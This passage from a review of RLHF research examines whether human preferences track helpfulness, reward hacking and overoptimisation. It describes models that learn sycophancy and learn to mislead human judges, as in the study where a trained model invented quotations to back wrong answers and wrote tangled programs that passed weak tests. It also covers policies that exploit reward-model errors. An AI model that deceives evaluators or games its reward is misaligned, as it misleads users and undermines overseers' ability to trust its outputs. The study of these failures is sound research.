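These figures leave out ties. In the last row, students' choices matched the faster mnemonic on 24 of 59 pairs. That is below half, but with so few pairs the shortfall could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that students prefer mnemonics that slow their learning.

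The measure of learning is also rougher than Planorama's. There were about 3.5 learning records for each pair, or fewer than two students per mnemonic. One student who already partly knew a word could decide which mnemonic counted as better. With labels this noisy, agreement would be close to 50% even if students were fairly good judges.

The researchers also looked at individual students, and found almost no correlation (−0.06) between a student's rating of a mnemonic and the number of turns that student then needed. This avoids the problem of small groups, but differences in word difficulty can distort the result. A student might rightly rate the mnemonic for a very hard word highly and still need four turns to learn it. The study supports Planorama's result only weakly, and it covers learning within a study session, not what students remembered a month later.

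### Programmers and their assistants

Programming assistants can collect preference data by recording every suggestion that a programmer accepts. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether these records reflect how much the assistant helps. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without an assistant, and the others each used one of seven language models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed (autocomplete) or answered questions in a chat window.

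The table combines both forms of help, except in columns that refer to only one. Programmers without an assistant took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
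| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved programmers time, yet they accepted its suggestions least often and rated it lowest. They complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as the other two models' replies.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three or four kinds of model. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so the mismatch is only in the order of the two CodeLlama models. The difference in their acceptance rates could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the difference in copying. No model clearly changed the number of tasks people completed. Each programmer used only one model, so nobody compared two answers side by side.

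A less prominent result is better evidence of a gap between what people prefer and what helps them. Programmers rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the two groups performed about equally well when they used the same kind of model. Chat may make the help more visible, because the programmer asks for something and gets it.

The researchers also tracked whether accepted code was still in the program up to a minute later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. This pattern matches the time savings better than the acceptance rates do. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, but by the time they decide what to keep, they have had a chance to try the code.

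### Ratings from people who have tried the advice

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of programming students, found closer agreement between opinion and results. It examined 10,235 code submissions from students in an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. When code failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could rate the comment.

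The researchers used a language model to judge whether each comment had influenced the student's next attempt and whether the student had applied it correctly. The model also scored the comment's teaching quality, on points such as whether it located the mistake and avoided giving away the answer. Students tended to call a comment helpful when they had managed to use it, and their ratings were more closely associated with the two measures of use than with teaching quality.

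Part of this agreement comes from the rating scale itself. The top rating was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed", so students were partly reporting whether their code now worked. The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preferences, but it suggests that it would be better to ask raters what happened when they tried the advice.

An answer can help someone finish a task without helping them learn. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which found that unrestricted AI help improved students' results on maths practice but left them doing worse when they later worked alone. A student could sincerely rate that help highly for improving their practice results, and the rating would not reflect the later harm.

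### What expert tutors prefer and what students learn

In StudentBench, Northcutt and colleagues measured learning on a much larger scale. They gave 2,383 students a practice GRE test, an hour of teaching and then a second test. They randomly assigned each student to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, and by about as much as those with human tutors.

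Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans that the AI tutors had written, without knowing which model wrote which. The experts preferred the plans and practice problems of Anthropic's models, especially Opus, and the differences between most pairs of models were too large to be explained by chance. Learning gains varied much less between models, and some models that the experts ranked low still produced gains on a par with human tutoring.

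This looks like another gap between preference and benefit, but the study can't measure it precisely. Students' gains varied so much that the average for any one AI tutor is uncertain by roughly 2.5 points either way, which is large next to a total benefit of 6 points. The experts' favourites could have helped students more without the study detecting it. The experts also saw only the lesson plans and practice problems, while students spent most of the hour in conversation with the tutor.

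Northcutt and colleagues suspect that reply speed explains part of the difference. Average reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds. In maths, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, those who wrote more got more practice problems right, and those who got more right learned more. The researchers didn't vary the speed deliberately, and the pattern wasn't clear in the verbal sessions. Still, an expert can't tell from a finished lesson plan how quickly the model that wrote it replies.

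The experts and the students agreed on one point, the quality of the answers to practice problems. Students could press a button to dispute an answer, and they did so less often with the tutors whose problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.71 in maths). Disputes don't measure errors exactly, because students may dispute a correct answer. But preference should be most reliable here, since an expert can check whether an answer key is right by reading it.

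Tutors' approval and students' results were also both favorable in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi. Human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved most of the messages it drafted. Students who had its help got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by a human tutor alone. The 5.5-point difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range is −1.4 to 12.4 points. The supervisors were also judging whether a message was good enough to send, which is easier than judging which of two good messages would teach more.

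### Choosing the assistant that agrees

In maths and vocabulary, people at least want the answer that works, but when they ask for personal advice, they may want other things as well. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. The sycophantic assistant in the study actively affirmed whatever view the user held.

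In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged the user's views. All three ran on GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and format. When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split.

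The participants also gave reasons for their choices. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but about as likely to say it gave the most useful advice, so usefulness doesn't explain why more people chose it. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said its advice was objective.

A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group rated theirs. But they showed no gain in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others.

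These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. They also didn't check whether people's problems got better, which would be the closest equivalent of a solved maths question. The experiment does show that people can keep rating an assistant as more helpful for weeks without any sign of the wider benefits the researchers looked for.

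*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of harm. In the study, beginners used an assistant to look for faults in machine-learning models. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant did poorly because it reinforced their misconceptions and they relied on it too much. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy, so they could hardly have rated an answer lower for it in a comparison.

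### When the preference is part of the help

For some requests, there is no result to measure apart from the person's preference. If someone asks for a limerick about their cat and likes one version better, that version has helped them more. The same goes for the tone of a birthday message or a choice between two names for a boat. A study of which limerick helped people more would have to use a preference comparison, asking them which one they enjoyed more.

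This argument works only if the person choosing is the person who asked. A contractor who picks the funnier limerick is predicting a stranger's taste and may be wrong, just as Planorama's users were about plans. Many requests are also only partly a matter of taste. A cover letter should sound like the applicant, who can best judge that, but it should also get the applicant an interview.

Emotional support is a harder case, since feeling understood is much of what people seek. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI, then talked to one or the other. The AI's advantage in ratings came mainly from people who had asked for an AI and got one. The AI's replies showed no matching difference in empathy when a language model scored them, so the benefit seems to lie in how people experienced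 the replies. Choosing may not have caused the advantage, since people who like talking to AI are also more likely to ask for it. Either way, a developer who ignored the preference would have given some of these people a worse conversation.

Feeling understood may be all that someone grieving for a parent needs, but someone deciding whether to cut off a friend also needs to hear if they are being unfair. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that many people would choose the assistant that doesn't tell them this.

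Preferences can also rule out answers that work but people have good reason to reject. One mnemonic in the flashcard study linked "obtuse" to "abuse" and implied that victims of abuse are slow to understand. The student who saw it learned the word in a single turn, so a developer who trained only on learning speed would have counted the mnemonic as a success. But it got the lowest possible rating and no votes.

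The researchers therefore combined choices, ratings and learning into one estimate of each mnemonic's effectiveness, and trained a model on that estimate. GPT-4, used as a stand-in for human preferences, compared this model's mnemonics with those of a model trained on choices alone. It chose the combined model's mnemonics 28% of the time and the other model's 18%, with the rest tied. No students studied with the new mnemonics, so it is unknown whether they would help students learn faster.

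## Why the link with helpfulness can break under optimisation

Even if raters usually pick the more helpful answer, training on their picks can make a model less helpful. Any link between reward and helpfulness is measured on sampled answers that people rated, and most of these come from the base policy. Training changes how often the model gives each kind of answer, so the link may no longer hold.

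### Three kinds of answer

The following example is constructed, with simple numbers that don't come from any study. A base policy gives three kinds of answer to some question:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Reward | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Polished but wrong | 5% | 2 | −1 |

A wrong answer can plausibly score highest. Bai and colleagues' reward models, for instance, strongly favoured a fluent account of the Electoral College that gave the wrong numbers.

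Across the base policy's answers, reward and help have a correlation of about 0.38, so a random sample would show that higher-scoring answers tend to help more. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales, as in the exact solution described earlier.

| β | Polished but wrong | Mean reward | Mean help | Correlation of reward and help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
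| 0.5 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.33 | 0.14 | −0.78 |
| 3 | 66% | 1.64 | −0.33 | −0.94 |

Training changes the mix of answers, while each answer keeps the same reward and the same help. At first, sound answers mostly replace weak ones, so help rises, peaking at a β of about 0.54. Beyond that point, help falls because polished wrong answers gain share faster than sound ones do. From just above β = 1, sound answers become rarer too. Mean reward rises all the way, so it does not show the fall in help.

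Random error in the rewards would not by itself cause this fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a case where the reward equals true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed. If quality and error have the same variance, half of any gain in reward is, on average, a real gain in quality, so average quality keeps rising with reward. In the constructed example, the error instead depends on the kind of answer. The reward is exactly right for sound and weak answers but 3 points too high for polished wrong ones.

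### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build definitions around this kind of breakdown. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over what the base policy does:

> ρ = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / SD of proxy] × [(true − mean true) / SD of true] > 0

Averages and standard deviations (SDs) are taken under the base policy unless another policy is named. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

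The first definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as one that rewards a model for being useless. The second sets a natural threshold, since a developer whose policy falls below it would have done better not to train. But this threshold is lenient. If help is the true reward in the constructed example, reward hacking does not begin until just above β = 1, while users start losing out at about half that strength.

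One test case is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when the cars drive roughly as people do. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on ordinary driving did not reveal the problem.

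Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

> true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's answers, minus 1. In the constructed example, the bound at β = 0.5 guarantees that help rises by at least 0.028, and the actual rise is 0.038. At β = 2 the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee a rise.

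The bound would be useful to a developer who knew ρ. Estimating ρ requires measuring how much a sample of the base policy's answers helps people, and developers seldom run such outcome studies. A correlation with raters' opinions is easier to obtain, but it would give a bound on approval rather than on helpfulness.

### Which behaviours become more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for training to increase any behaviour that someone can score, such as flattery, hedging or the use of lists:

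> change in the behaviour = Cov(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance and the average are both computed over the base policy's answers.

This follows from the form of the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(β × reward) and divides by the old average of that factor. The behaviour's new average is therefore the old average of behaviour × exp(β × reward), divided by the old average of exp(β × reward). Subtracting the behaviour's old average leaves the covariance between the behaviour and exp(β × reward) under the old policy, divided by the old average of exp(β × reward).

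Helpfulness can itself be treated as the behaviour. In the constructed example, it covaries positively with exp(β × reward) at β = 0.5 but negatively at β = 2. As β grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, until the 5% of answers that are polished but wrong outweigh the rest.

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the change is roughly β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. If an answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the behaviour becomes more common when answers that show it score higher, on average, than answers that don't. An ordinary correlation between reward and help therefore predicts only the first steps of training.

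Stronger optimisation can also undo harm done by weaker optimisation. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake scores 1, while answers that correct it score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3, so weak optimisation makes them more common. But at β = 2, the average weight is 7.4 for agreeing answers and 41 for correcting ones, so agreement becomes rarer. Shapira and colleagues use a general version of this case to show that the difference in average scores doesn't determine what happens at high β.

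Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with the exponential replaced by a power of the answer's rank. If U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and ties are negligible, then:

> change in the behaviour = N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

Choosing the highest-scoring of N = 16 answers makes an answer at the 95th percentile about seven times as common and a median answer about 2,000 times less common. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them.

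In the constructed example, best-of-3 raises mean help from 0.45 to 0.62, because a sound answer is usually among the three. With 16 draws, there is a 56% chance that at least one answer is polished and wrong. The reward model picks such an answer whenever one appears, so mean help falls to −0.12.

The size of the change also depends on how often the base policy already shows the behaviour. For a yes-or-no behaviour with probability p, the formula contains the factor p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but about 0.001 at p = 0.1%. If agreeing answers always score one point more than correcting ones and β = 1, a base policy that agrees with a false claim half the time rises to 73%, while one that agrees 0.1% of the time rises only to 0.27%.

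Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when a base policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. This holds for moderate optimisation, but at β = 5 the same one-point advantage would raise the rate from 0.1% to 13%.

### From rater bias to rewards for agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. Their definition excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

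They trace the reward gap to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They measure rater bias as the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices exactly and the data is unlimited, this measure equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Weak optimisation will then increase sycophancy if the bias is positive.

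Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without getting a higher learned reward on average. Suppose they win 60% of the time in 90% of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, perhaps because the agreeing answers there are absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but the log odds are 0.41 in the common pairs and −4.6 in the rare ones, so the average is about −0.1 and the learned reward slightly favours correction.

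The rule can fail if no set of scores fits the choices, as in Xing's three-answer example. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters' average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward is 0.07 higher for correction. They prove that a large enough bias still produces a reward gap in the same direction. How large it must be depends on how badly the model fits.

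Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own prompts. Anthropic's raters did this in 2022, and visitors to public arenas often do. The conjecture is plausible but untested. A developer could check it by having a second group judge the same pairs of answers.

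### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that draws on quizzes such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it can. In others the user challenges the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure.

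For each prompt, the researchers had the model generate 128 answers, 64 with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers: a DeBERTa model (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion).

Responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than responses that corrected them on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's reply. The reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, so optimising against them should have made answers more accurate.

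To test that prediction, the researchers sorted the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction. They then ran best-of-N on answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained only to imitate example answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the imitation-only version across the full set of prompts.

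The best-of-N result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It still shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The PPO comparison is closer to real training but involves only one pair of models.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. Answers written under an instruction to support the user may also be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to that style. They also didn't control for length. Some prompts contain no mistake to correct, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

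### Penalising agreement

If training amplifies agreement because agreement earns extra reward, a developer can subtract the extra. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy at the base policy's level. For each prompt that contains a false belief, it lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by

> λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀))

where M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average among the others. When agreement has no advantage, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, the resulting one is closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced.

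The same formula works for other faults. In the constructed example at β = 2, lowering the reward of polished wrong answers by 1.26 keeps their share at 5%. The share of sound answers rises to 85%, and mean help is 0.80 instead of 0.14.

That improvement assumes a detector that recognises every polished wrong answer, and a developer with such a detector would have little need for raters to judge accuracy. Detecting agreement is easier, but the developer must also know which prompts contain false beliefs, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. People can also endorse a view by omission, which a detector may miss. Training against an imperfect detector rewards the failures it misses, so the penalty is itself a proxy that a model can exploit. Setting a separate λ for every prompt would also be impractical, and a single λ for all prompts limits sycophancy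 only on average.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the internal activations of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

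In one test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems, sometimes after the user had said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. As the number of answers in best-of-N selection rose to 32, selecting with the original reward made the comments depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting with the penalised reward made them depend less.

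This is good evidence that the penalty works under mild optimisation. But choosing among 32 ordinary answers gives a model little chance to find ways around the probe, and the researchers note that probes can be brittle. They also left for later work whether the penalty makes comments worse in other respects. For example, if the probe classified all praise as sycophancy, the penalty could produce needlessly harsh comments on good poems.

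### What the KL penalty can protect against

The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, which applies to every kind of error at once. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

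The researchers chose the best penalty using the true reward, which a developer can't see. The larger reward model was also only a stand-in for people, and it was hackable under enough optimisation, so the researchers didn't train a policy on it for comparison.

KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. At β = 3 in the constructed example, two thirds of answers are polished and wrong, yet the KL divergence is only about 1.5, below the 1.8 or so that best-of-16, a common setting, normally reaches. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

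They also found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without it scored equally well on the reward model that stood in for human judgement, although they warn that this may depend on training settings. If the finding holds generally, leaving the penalty out is less risky than it seems, provided training stops in time. Some recent work omits it, including the training of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

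### When extreme errors are too common

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger. They prove that under such errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy, but are no more useful than it.

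Suppose one answer in a billion is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original policy. If rewards followed a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion answer would score only about six standard deviations above average. Giving it 1% of the time would add 0.06 standard deviations to the average reward, with the same KL divergence.

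Such policies exist in theory, but training might not find them. A reassuring counterpart to the proof shows that loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy ever more useful if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia and the other called Starling. Scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings of text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling scores too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 and raised average reward by less than 0.03. A more thorough search might find worse examples.

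In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the original sign. This preserves the order of answers but greatly exaggerates the extremes. When they trained a small Qwen model on these rewards with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. With a Rényi penalty, which is harsher on answers whose probability has grown many times over, the score rose and levelled off.

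They saw the same contrast with unaltered rewards when they trained a model to find meaningless strings of text that fooled a reward model. But both penalties had the same numerical weight in these experiments, and the kind of Rényi penalty they used is never smaller than the KL penalty for the same policy. Some of its advantage may come simply from being stricter. Comparing it with heavier KL penalties could settle this.

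The chi-squared divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is similarly strict. For the policy that gives the one-in-a-billion answer 1% of the time, it is about 100,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues theoretically that a chi-squared penalty can offset the errors a reward model makes on the new policy's answers. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL, but this difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the practical benefit is uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against the worst reward consistent with a given correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in several environments.

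Best-of-N avoids the most extreme failures without any penalty, because it can make an answer at most N times as common. With N = 16, a one-in-a-billion answer becomes at most a 16-in-a-billion answer. This limit doesn't prevent the polished wrong answers in the constructed example, which make up 5% of the samples, because 16 draws will include at least one of them more often than not.

Help falls in that example because the reward model's errors depend on the kind of answer. Heavy tails can't explain the fall, since rewards never exceed 2. The dependence breaks the other condition in Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result. They think real reward models probably break that condition too, and they offer this as the likely reason Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under heavy optimisation even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed.

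## What models learned in training experiments

Gao and colleagues tracked this decline in quality with a reward model instead of human raters, because human raters would have had to make too many judgements. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the smaller models, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

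### The point where more optimisation hurts

With both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy:

> best-of-N: gold score = d × (u − v × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (u − v × log d)

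The base policy's average score is set to 0. u determines how steeply the gold score rises at first, and v determines how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues call these α and β, and the values differ by method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = u/(2v), where the gold score is u²/(4v), so halving v doubles the highest score. The table uses invented values, u = 1 and v = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
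|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, a developer gets most of the benefit by N = 16, and drawing 60,000 answers gives a worse result than drawing 16. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

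Larger reward models had a smaller v, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

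Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar gold score, so the same KL limit would not suit both methods.

The formula also suggests that collecting fresh comparisons during training would help. If a developer covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be higher by v × d × log k. This prediction assumes that u and v stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

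These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the gold model that labelled its training data. They can't test whether the labels themselves favoured helpful answers, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. As an example of labels that favour the wrong behaviour, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

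### Newer tests of the curves

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but too much of it can still make a model's answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge how often a model's answers beat human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

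In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much extra data helps. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of N that gave the highest gold score.

The gain at that best point grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, this is because a set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so it can at most identify the best of them. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. This limit is 4.5 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and only 4.9 for 100,000.

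The results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to the amount of data, or to its square root. They hardly distinguish the proposed formula from a plain logarithm, which fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers instead drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. Such reversals are most likely when two answers have similar gold scores. Real raters can also err consistently in one direction, which this noise doesn't imitate. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training for later work.

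### When people judged the trained models

To find out whether training improves answers or only makes them look better, researchers need tasks with known right answers and human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs.

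The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated one. People in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, although a correct program had to pass every test, 34 on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's later verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

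Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork then judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups judged whether a single answer was correct, rather than choosing between two. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer was produced before or after training.

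| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were barely more accurate. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise in approval. People didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

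The reading model's wrong answers were harder to catch after training. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the person judging it cited those figures as a reason to agree.

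After training, the model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so people relied more on running tests. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and people judged their answers to 160 of the same questions. Accuracy rose, and the models misled people much less than those trained on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

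### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code for the reading experiments and reported, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that neither reward model was given the passage. This was a serious problem because the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

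The language model had seen little of the passage either. The code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that can't work out the answer can raise its reward only by arguing better.

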